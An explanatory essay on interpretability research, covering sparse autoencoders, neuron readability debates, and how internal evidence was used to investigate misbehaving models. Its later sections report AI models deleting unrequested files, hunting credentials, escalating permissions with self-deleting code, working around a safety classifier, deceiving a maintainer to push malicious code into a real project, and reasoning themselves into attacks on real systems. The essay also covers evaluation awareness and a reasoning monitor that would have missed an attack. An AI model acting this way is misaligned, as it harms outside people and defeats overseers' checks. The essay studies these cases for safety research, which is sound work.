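The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the strengths multiplied by *λ*. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise training could lower the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller. Many later designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

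Suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions above and receives the activation (3, 4). It could rebuild this as chess with a strength of 5, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), or as contracts with a strength of 3 plus recipes with a strength of 4. Both have zero reconstruction error. With *λ* = 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for chess alone and 0.7 for contracts plus recipes, so chess alone gives the lower total. Reducing the strength of chess to 4.95 lowers the total slightly further, to 0.4975, because the error is then 0.05² = 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.495. The penalty therefore also makes the autoencoder understate how strong a feature is.

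A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations from a small number of features. If one activation could be rebuilt either from a single chess feature or from a contract feature and a recipe feature together, the autoencoder will tend to use the chess feature, because its training assumes that few features are active at once. If the text was a contract with a recipe in it, the autoencoder has rebuilt the activation almost perfectly but given the wrong explanation.

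The same preference causes a fault called feature absorption. An autoencoder might have one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". If their directions are at right angles and both have a strength of 1, their total strength is 2, whereas a single direction halfway between them needs a strength of only about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn a feature for "short" that already includes beginning with S, and the general feature then doesn't activate on that word. Barez and colleagues discuss absorption and two other faults. Some features never activate, and others change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

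Early results were nevertheless impressive. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers had a person rate how easy the neurons and features of a small one-layer language model were to interpret, on a 14-point scale. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even form a hypothesis about it.

### Tests against plain probes

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features that people can name are useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They compared a linear probe that used the whole activation with classifiers that used only a few autoencoder features. They had predicted that the classifiers using autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar requests, because a classifier that relies on a recognisable concept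 should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples.

The prediction was wrong. The plain probe was almost perfect, both on requests like those in its training data and on unfamiliar kinds. A classifier using a single feature could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 features did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse than the plain probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half of that gap. A plain probe trained on the rebuilt activations also did worse on unfamiliar requests, so the autoencoder had probably discarded some relevant information. The same team later explained its change of aims in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which reports similarly poor results when researchers used the features to make a model forget something.

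Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked beyond harmful requests in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which covered 113 datasets under conditions where nameable features might help, such as few examples or many wrong labels. A method will usually win on some datasets by luck, so they tested whether including the autoencoder improved results overall. For each dataset, they chose the classifier that did best on validation data, first with the autoencoder's classifiers among the options and then without them. The autoencoder won on some datasets, but including it brought no consistent gain.

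Heap, Lawson and colleagues raised a different doubt in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on untrained transformers with random weights. An automated rater scored the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, and each word occurs in only a small fraction of texts, so an autoencoder can recover readable features that reflect only the text. These features tend to be simple and often respond to a single word.

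This result shows that readability is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, though not that features from trained models are meaningless. It also shows that autoencoders need a control like the one random labels provide for probes.

### Looking for something unknown

The usual reply is that these tests used autoencoders for a job that suits probes. Someone training a probe for harmful requests has to know what to look for and have labelled examples. An autoencoder needs no labels and produces a list of features that researchers can search for ones they didn't expect. DeepMind's team kept autoencoders as a tool for this kind of search.

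In their own study, the researchers used the features in the classifiers to spot accidental patterns in the training data, which they then removed. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without an autoencoder could catch such problems too. The findings from the search through Claude Sonnet 4.5's features are also less surprising because the model had already written that it was being tested.

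A sparse autoencoder can suggest useful ideas even if many of its features are misleading, provided that researchers test those ideas. The best example comes from a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, which found a feature that Claude 3.5 Haiku used both to add numbers and to work out a journal's year of publication. Nobody training a probe for arithmetic would have thought to collect examples from bibliographies. The researchers confirmed the feature's role by replacing it.

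Neurons are now an alternative to autoencoders for this job as well. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons, which required no extra training, helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Results with autoencoders are similar, in that a labelled probe is hard to beat when people already know what they want to detect.

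### Hendrycks and Hiscott on compression

In their 2025 article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object to the goal of understanding a model from its parts, even with better autoencoders. They argue that a large model is a complex system, whose behaviour comes from a huge number of weak interactions, and that such systems can't be compressed into a description short enough for a person to grasp without losing what matters. They recommend working from the top down instead, by studying patterns spread across many activations and how these relate to behaviour.

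The size of the models makes the argument plausible. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, about as much as 230,000 long books. Some of that is surely redundant, but a description that fits in one book would have to leave out nearly everything. Meteorologists face the same difficulty with air, and they forecast with temperature and pressure rather than by following molecules.

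A long explanation can still be useful. Nobody can remember all the source code of an operating system, but programmers can find the part responsible for a fault and understand it. If a model's parts were as clear as good source code, investigators could look up only the relevant ones. AI agents could do much of the reading, although people would then have to decide how far to trust them.

This reply holds only if each part can be understood on its own and any single question involves a manageable number of parts. The complete explanations of small networks that add numbers met both conditions, but addition was the only task those networks performed.

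### Cammarata rereads the cat and car neuron

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire thinks the first requirement is mostly met. In 2019, while working on image models, he and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition to the field. In October 2026 he argued that they had misunderstood it. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* says researchers can study a network's own neurons without first training an autoencoder to untangle them.

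His first evidence is the neuron for cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts have in common, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises *MIT Technology Review*'s report on the essay. On this view, the neuron always responded to one simple feature, and the researchers mistakenly described it by the objects in the pictures that activated it.

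People can find a resemblance between almost any two things if they look long enough, so the new description needs to predict something. If the neuron detects the shape, it should respond to V-shaped objects that are neither cats nor cars, and only weakly to a car seen from an angle that hides the V. If it stores two unrelated concepts, it should respond to cats and cars from many angles and ignore other V shapes.

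The circuit found in 2019 seemed to spread a car feature across several dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the feature there for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, with improvements that help deep layers learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new one. When he trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. The superposition account implies that smaller networks should instead pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron.

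This is good evidence that an image model of that size doesn't need to mix unrelated concepts. It is weaker evidence about models with the original design, since the improvements might have changed how the network stores information. To address this, Cammarata also retrained the original design and followed its least readable neurons as they developed. He describes them as gradually extending their responses to related things, which he calls recursive generalisation. A language-model neuron that first responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to two unrelated things.

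He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many readers took this estimate as the headline result.

### Objections, and the tests that followed

The essay attracted extravagant praise, but some researchers objected. *Media Monitor* reports that Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor, considered it little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much.

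In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) called the pace of innovation incredible and complained about how readily outsiders dismiss the field, so his criticism does not seem to come from hostility to interpretability. It was fair when he made it, because Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and its language-model figures as preliminary. Researchers have since tested parts of the hypothesis.

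*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper that Cammarata also co-wrote, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many MLPs. AI agents experimented on the model's neurons and wrote a description of each. Given a description, another model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

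The second result is impressive because it shows that the descriptions work on new text. The 95% figure is easier to overrate. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 100 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. In 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but would also flag 495 of the other 9,900. Only about 16% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron. Random text is also an easy comparison. Telling a passage about Colorado from a random one requires much less precision than telling it from a passage about Utah.

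Tigges and colleagues set a stricter test. They switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair, so the descriptions were accurate enough to do more than label the neuron. But repairing one neuron doesn't show how well the model would predict if simulations replaced thousands of neurons at once and their errors accumulated.

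Work at Anthropic provides some support from outside Goodfire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions on two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely (the tool is called John the Ripper). In the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

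So Cammarata seems to have been right that many neurons are easier to understand than researchers thought. But Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects superposition in the running total that passes from layer to layer, where a model needs to compress information much more. Many sparse autoencoders work on that running total, so they would still be needed even if neurons were readable.

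Interference there would also complicate the next step, working out how the parts interact. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even perfectly separated features have to affect one another through the running total, which has too few dimensions to keep them all apart. Two features can then have a strong connection that is useless or even harmful, and someone reading a list of connections could mistake it for part of a mechanism.

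### What the percentages count

Hilton's "less than 0.01%" and Cammarata's "about 90%" measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Any such percentage depends on what counts as a part of the model and on when a part counts as understood.

In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The rise from 1.7% to 90% reflects changes in the model, the tools and the standard. A tool can make a neuron's responses look unrelated when they are not. One neuron, for example, responded to texts about the *Titanic* and to others that seemed unrelated. It was often predicting that the next word would be "boat", but the tool missed this because it looked only at earlier words. Cammarata also says that the figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it and on what they count as "one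 thing", and he treats it as a rough guide.

The share of neurons a model needs depends just as much on how they are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the MLPs that handled each token, or 7.8%, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) notes in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that they also kept every neuron in an extra MLP that handles every token. Once that MLP is included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If the strongest neurons are instead chosen from all the active ones together, the model needs 12% for the same loss.

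The group then tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had a perfect ten-word description, the account of a single token would be nearly three million words long. This supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument even if Cammarata is right about every neuron. But explaining one behaviour may require far fewer neurons. inneratom-ai credits Transluce with showing that circuits of neurons can be small and still accurate, and in one grammar test about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb.

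A model can also be badly damaged even when its loss rises only slightly. Loss recovered, a common score for autoencoders, compares the rise in loss from using the autoencoder's rebuilt activations with the rise from setting the activations to zero. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.3 with the rebuilt activations, and 12.0 with the activations set to zero. The autoencoder has recovered (12.0 − 2.3)/(12.0 − 2.0) = 97% of the loss. The score is this high only because setting the activations to zero raises the loss so much.

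Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed measuring the damage from inserting an autoencoder by how much training compute would produce an equally good model. By his estimate, inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually left a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling found that loss falls roughly as the 0.05 power of training compute. By that rule, the 2.9% rise in loss is equivalent to losing about 44% of the compute. The rule is too rough to give a reliable figure for Qwen3.6, but it shows why a small rise in loss does not necessarily mean a small loss of ability.

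| What researchers counted | Result | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Poles of neurons with one main job, in Qwen3-32B (Cammarata) | About 90% | How neurons work together |
| Neurons in the chosen MLPs needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9% (Tigges and colleagues) | 7.8% | What those neurons do, and what the removed ones do in rare cases |
| Training compute that would match a model with an autoencoder inserted (Bushnaq) | Under 10%, or under 1% | Whether the features are meaningful |

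Hilton's figure makes more sense as a judgement of how well researchers understand the way the parts work together. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons and so nearly 900 billion pairs of them. Researchers who had explained a million pairs would have covered about 0.0001%. That percentage is too low as a measure of progress, since most pairs probably barely interact, and Turner and colleagues add that some strong connections are only interference. Nobody knows how many interactions an explanation would have to cover, so Hilton's 0.01% is better read as "almost none" than as a measurement. Cammarata himself accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

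Averages can also hide gaps in an explanation that matter for safety. Bushnaq suggests that someone could destroy 95% of GPT-4's circuits without changing its outputs very much, because the remaining 5% might be enough to predict the most common tokens. An explanation that covered only the remaining 5% would score well on almost any average over ordinary text. If the model had a dangerous ability that it rarely used, the circuits for it could easily be among the 95% that the explanation left out.

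## Internal evidence in the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5

A very incomplete account of a model can be enough to investigate why it did one particular thing. Anthropic relied on such an account in April 2026, when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a model so skilled at hacking that the company offered it only to selected partners for defensive work. It did so again in September, after Claude models had attacked real computer systems during tests. In both investigations, researchers started with what a model did and wrote, then examined its activations for information missing from the text.

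### Reckless actions in Mythos Preview

By almost every measure Anthropic had, Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far. But early versions occasionally did something drastic to finish a task, such as deleting files the user had not asked them to delete, or changing a live database in answer to a question about it. Anthropic reviewed the first version for 24 hours before letting its staff use it widely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after this review, during monitored internal use.

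The researchers therefore had transcripts to work from. In one that Anthropic describes, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign, and the user replied that it had managed to sign before. The model then searched the system for credentials, and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it.

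The transcript doesn't show whether the model registered the risk. A sparse-autoencoder feature for security risks and data leaks activated when the model first inspected the running programs, and grew stronger as the model searched their memory. Another feature, labelled "unsafe and risky code", peaked when the model suggested reading the memory directly. Descriptions from an activation verbaliser included "longshot" and "risky". Anthropic concluded that the model represented these actions as unsafe, but found no clear evidence that it represented them as wrong. Features for persisting after failure and for trying a fallback were also active, so the researchers speculated that the drive to finish the task had outweighed the risk.

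Such labels can easily mislead. In another transcript, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed that the classifier was right, then wrote the script so that the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of them. On their own, these features suggest bad faith, but the verbaliser described the model as treating the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking that the model was getting round a check, not a judgement that doing so was wrong. This reading is plausible but not certain, because verbalisers can invent details.

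Internal evidence contributed most where the model gave an innocent explanation for its actions. One early version gained permissions it was not supposed to have, using code that deleted itself after running. The model wrote in a code comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. The verbaliser described the self-deletion as "cleanup to avoid detection", and a feature for strategic manipulation was active as the model ran the cleanup.

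In another case, the model had been told not to read the records that held the answer to its task, but it wrote too broad a search and saw the answer anyway. No worrying features were active as it wrote the search, which suggests this was an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the answer with an error range it thought would not arouse suspicion. But it had written that reasoning down, so the features mostly confirmed what a careful reader could already see.

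### Calm directions and destructive actions

Features that are active during a bad action may not have caused it. To test for causes, Anthropic's researchers took real programming sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, and cut each one off just before the action. They had the model continue from there many times while they steered its activations along different directions, and counted how often it did something destructive.

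Some of these directions represented emotions, and the researchers found them by comparing the model's activations on stories about characters who felt each emotion. Others represented personality traits, and were found by comparing text from models prompted to act out different personalities. The model was less careful when it was calmer.

| Direction added | Stops to reason before acting | Destructive actions |
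|---|---|---|
| Peaceful, relaxed | Less often | More |
| Frustrated, paranoid | More often | Fewer |
| Perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More often | Fewer |

The middle column suggests why. Steering with calm directions made the model more likely to act at once instead of writing out some reasoning first, and reasoning tended to make it notice the risks. Without steering, positive emotions were more active just before destructive actions than before comparable points where the model stopped to reason. This correlation is consistent with the steering result, but both come from an early version of the model in which the problem was more pronounced.

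Most surprisingly, when Anthropic steered with the "unsafe and risky code" feature in the session where the model had hunted for credentials, both adding and subtracting the feature reduced the hunting. Adding it should have increased the hunting if the feature drove risky behaviour, and subtracting it should have done so if the feature worked as an alarm. With the feature subtracted, the model did not consider searching the running programs and tried to do the job by ordinary means. With it added, the model more often stopped, said the task was unsafe and refused.

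In some other settings, adding a moderate amount of such a feature made the bad action more common, but adding more made it rarer. Anthropic thinks these features carry both the idea of the action and a sense that it is bad. To illustrate how that could work, suppose the model's chance of taking the action is its chance of thinking of it multiplied by its chance of not refusing once it has.

| Feature | Thinks of the action | Does not refuse | Takes the action |
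|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracted | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Unaltered | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Moderate amount added | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Large amount added | 100% | 10% | 10% |

In support of this explanation, the researchers report that the ten emotion directions closest to the feature were all negative, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. The resemblance is faint, with a cosine similarity of 0.13, or an angle of about 83°. However, unrelated directions in so many dimensions would usually be even closer to 90°.

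Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it and the words it promotes. The label can describe that text accurately but still poorly predict how the feature affects behaviour. A monitor that raises an alarm when the "unsafe and risky code" feature is very active might flag many runs in which the model is about to refuse. A developer who permanently suppressed the feature might stop the credential hunting but also lose refusals that depend on it.

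### Back to the training data

Anthropic also tested whether post-training had caused the misbehaviour. Its researchers cut off transcripts just before a bad action and had both the pretrained and finished models continue them. Cheating on tasks and doing more than the user asked were more common in the finished model, while deception and destructive actions were somewhat less common.

The researchers could not trace these changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training. In some cases they used a much cruder method, searching the training data for phrases and commands typical of the behaviour, and found examples that had rewarded something very similar. Using the training data had also been the quickest way to find the answer in the 2025 auditing game.

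Features helped the researchers find faults in training that they might otherwise have missed. They regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and picked out those in which a feature of concern was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Another Claude model then sorted the results. In one transcript, the task required deleting files, but a bug left the model without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active as it planned this. The solution was valid, so a score based on the result would have shown nothing wrong. Anthropic worried that rewarding such workarounds could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

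Anthropic fixed some of the faults it found this way, but never rewarded or penalised the model for its feature activations. This was sensible, because a model trained to suppress a feature might learn to misbehave without activating it.

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview mainly because of the model's hacking ability, which behavioural tests had measured. The internal evidence was not the basis for this decision. The company judged the risk from misalignment to be very low, but higher than for its earlier models.

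### Nine of 43 runs

In July 2026, UK AISI gave seven models a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters for hacking to measure the most that the models could do. The *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

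In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise, and deceived people to win approval for it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Nine in 43 is 21%, but that rate is a poor guide to how Mythos 5 behaves elsewhere. In some runs, faulty instructions made the exercise appear to have no permitted solution, though the model also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents used them.

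In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as being part of the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, clearer information might fix it. AISI and Anthropic shared their findings as they worked and published separate investigations on 23 October.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) presents AISI's results. When a model's record of a task grows too long, software replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from that. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code and added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of the model's actions.

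With about four added facts, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person, but even with 16 it attacked in every run. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. So the model could give the right answer without acting on it, much as a network can hold information that it doesn't use. Six of the seven models in the experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people.

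The AISI team attribute Mythos 5's mistake to "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each model used them. For instance, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human maintainer who used such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The arguments all favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

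That one-sidedness is suggestive, but the maintainer was real, so the only possible wrong answer was that the maintainer was simulated. A fairer test would include simulated targets and check whether the model makes as many bad arguments that they are real.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the most serious run in depth and then the other eight. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the case about as serious as an earlier one of its own, although Mythos 5 strayed somewhat less from its task because it tried permitted methods first. AISI's investigation was broader and compared models from two developers. Both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models compared. According to XenoSpectrum, recognising the harm early made an attack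 less likely, but an attack almost never stopped once it had begun.

### What Mythos 5's activations added

The AISI team worked from what the models did and wrote, and acknowledge that they had no clear way to verify a model's account of itself. Anthropic had gone further in September, when it assessed four incidents in its own cyber exercises. Claude was told in these exercises that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to get into a company's database.

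In July Anthropic said Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

Most of the evidence for the new view was behavioural. The researchers showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgement for about 1% of them.

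The researchers also replayed the point at which Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. This raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued the attack about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. Telling the model bluntly that it was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

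A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The momentum of the task may therefore explain some of the behaviour that looks like biased reasoning.

Two interpretability tools then gave hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) descriptions from the first tool, a natural language autoencoder, indicated that something was real. The second tool, which Anthropic calls the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. Where the model described its environment as simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

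Anthropic calls this evidence weak and inconclusive, and I think that is right. In one example, Mythos 5 wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, while the tool's output was that a real payment page had loaded. The page was real and the model had just read it, so the tool's output may have reflected the page rather than the model's hidden belief about it. Measuring how often the tool produces such output on a run where everything is simulated would help distinguish the two.

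The same problem affects the signs of rationalisation. In 103 of the 2,430 answers (about 4%) in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless, the descriptions repeatedly suggested that it was constructing a justification. But the model was writing an argument for carrying on, so a description that mentions a justification might only summarise the text.

Anthropic had a comparison for another model in the September assessment, an unreleased one used for research. That model often said it would not proceed against real targets and then continued anyway. The tool found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 such answers, and no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This is some evidence, but only 15 answers to the same question ended with the model stopping. If 5% of such answers contained signs of rationalisation, a sample of 15 would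 still contain none about half the time.

Claude Opus 4.7 did similar damage for a different reason. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 became much less likely to proceed. Two models that attack real companies may therefore need different corrections. The researchers could distinguish the reasons for the attacks by reading the models' reasoning and replaying edited transcripts.

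Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions more than its interpretability results, mainly because researchers have more experience with them. Its conclusions about Mythos 5 would stand without the internal evidence. Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. It found that a new monitor that reads the chain of thought after the fact would have missed Mythos 5's, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. A monitor that read activations might avoid this, but the internal signals were still too faint to support one.

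### Why later models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated exercises to see how common this behaviour was. They counted a model as attacking if it tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
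| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column makes the zero for GPT-5.5 less reassuring than the zero for Opus 5.5, because a more capable version might overcome the obstacles.

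Anthropic's models clearly improved after Mythos 5, and the two organisations explain this differently. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. Anthropic's September assessment had some evidence for this. Newer models did better on a test of biased reasoning that Anthropic kept out of training, and adding alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on that test.

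AISI replies that the later models were also much better at recognising alignment tests. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in its chain of thought in only 2% of runs, and identified the purpose of the test 45% of the time when asked. The later Anthropic models did both much more often, so AISI cannot say with confidence that they had become safer. AISI does not deny Anthropic's claim, which is only that training may have helped.

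A model that recognises an alignment test may hold back and look safer than it is, while a model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack more freely and look more dangerous than it is. In Anthropic's replication of the incident with the malicious package, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Their rates are far higher than in AISI's exercises, which shows how much the results depend on the scenario.

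Recognition alone could explain the improvement only if Mythos 5.1 recognised the test in almost every run. Suppose that it never attacked when it recognised a test, and otherwise attacked 60% of the time, as Mythos 5 did. To reach an overall rate of 0.3%, it would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs, because 60% × 0.5% = 0.3%. If it recognised only half of the tests, something else would have to explain why its attack rate in the other half was 0.6% instead of 60%. Recognition could be as common as 99.5%, since models don't always mention it. If it was less common, some of the improvement must have another cause, and training is the obvious candidate.

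Three experiments would help to settle the question.

| Experiment | Expected result if recognition explains the fall | Expected result if better conduct explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell Mythos 5 that it may be in an alignment test | Attacks become rare | Attacks stay common |
| Suppress recognition in Mythos 5.1 | Attacks rise towards 60% | Attacks stay rare |
| Train Mythos 5.1 again without the newer alignment exercises, and compare runs with similar levels of recognition | Little difference | More attacks without the exercises |

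AISI could do the first of these with its edited summaries. The result would show whether recognition is enough to stop an attack, but not whether it stopped Mythos 5.1. Suppression would test that more directly, but when Anthropic tried it on Mythos 5, some control directions changed the model's behaviour about as much as the real ones.

Retraining would be the most informative option and by far the most expensive. It could also show that the two explanations partly overlap, because exercises that teach a model to behave well may also teach it to recognize tests. Developers would then need to know whether the good behavior carries over to situations that don't resemble a test.

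### Who gets to look inside

Only Anthropic could suppress recognition in Mythos 5.1 or train it again without the newer exercises. AISI had unusually good access for an outside evaluator. It could run the models with their hacking filters off and read the full chain of thought of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, where ordinary users might see a summary or nothing. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could also read the unredacted transcripts of the incident. But the AISI team lacked information about training, which they say is why their evidence for the causes of the behaviour is indirect.

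Even that access depends partly on the developer. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without giving it to AISI first, which had not happened before. AISI had access by October, when it published results for the model, but this was too late to affect the release.

METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it access to other kinds of evidence for at least eight weeks. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the four incidents and interview employees, who have permission to share confidential information. AISI is also giving METR its own transcripts for an independent review. By interviewing employees, METR may learn which explanations they considered and dropped, which published reports are unlikely to describe in full.

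METR had a similar role in 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk and saw evidence that the public did not. It agreed with the company about the level of risk but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. This qualified agreement is more useful to outsiders than a simple endorsement, although they still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. The public version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has redactions. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

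Outsiders can check some kinds of evidence much more easily than others. Anthropic published the transcript of the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package, so anyone can read it and disagree with the company's interpretation. Outsiders can't check the claim that a feature for strategic manipulation was active, because they would need the model's activations and the sparse autoencoder, and they would want to see the features that Anthropic chose not to mention. The system card shows example texts for many features, which helps readers judge the labels. But the risky-code feature had a reasonable label and still behaved unexpectedly, which only people who could steer the model could discover.

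### What OpenAI and Google publish

The measure of metagaming in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra is easier to understand than a list of features, but it covers only written reasoning. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports an outside test, run before the model's release, in which it carried out more attacks than OpenAI's earlier models.

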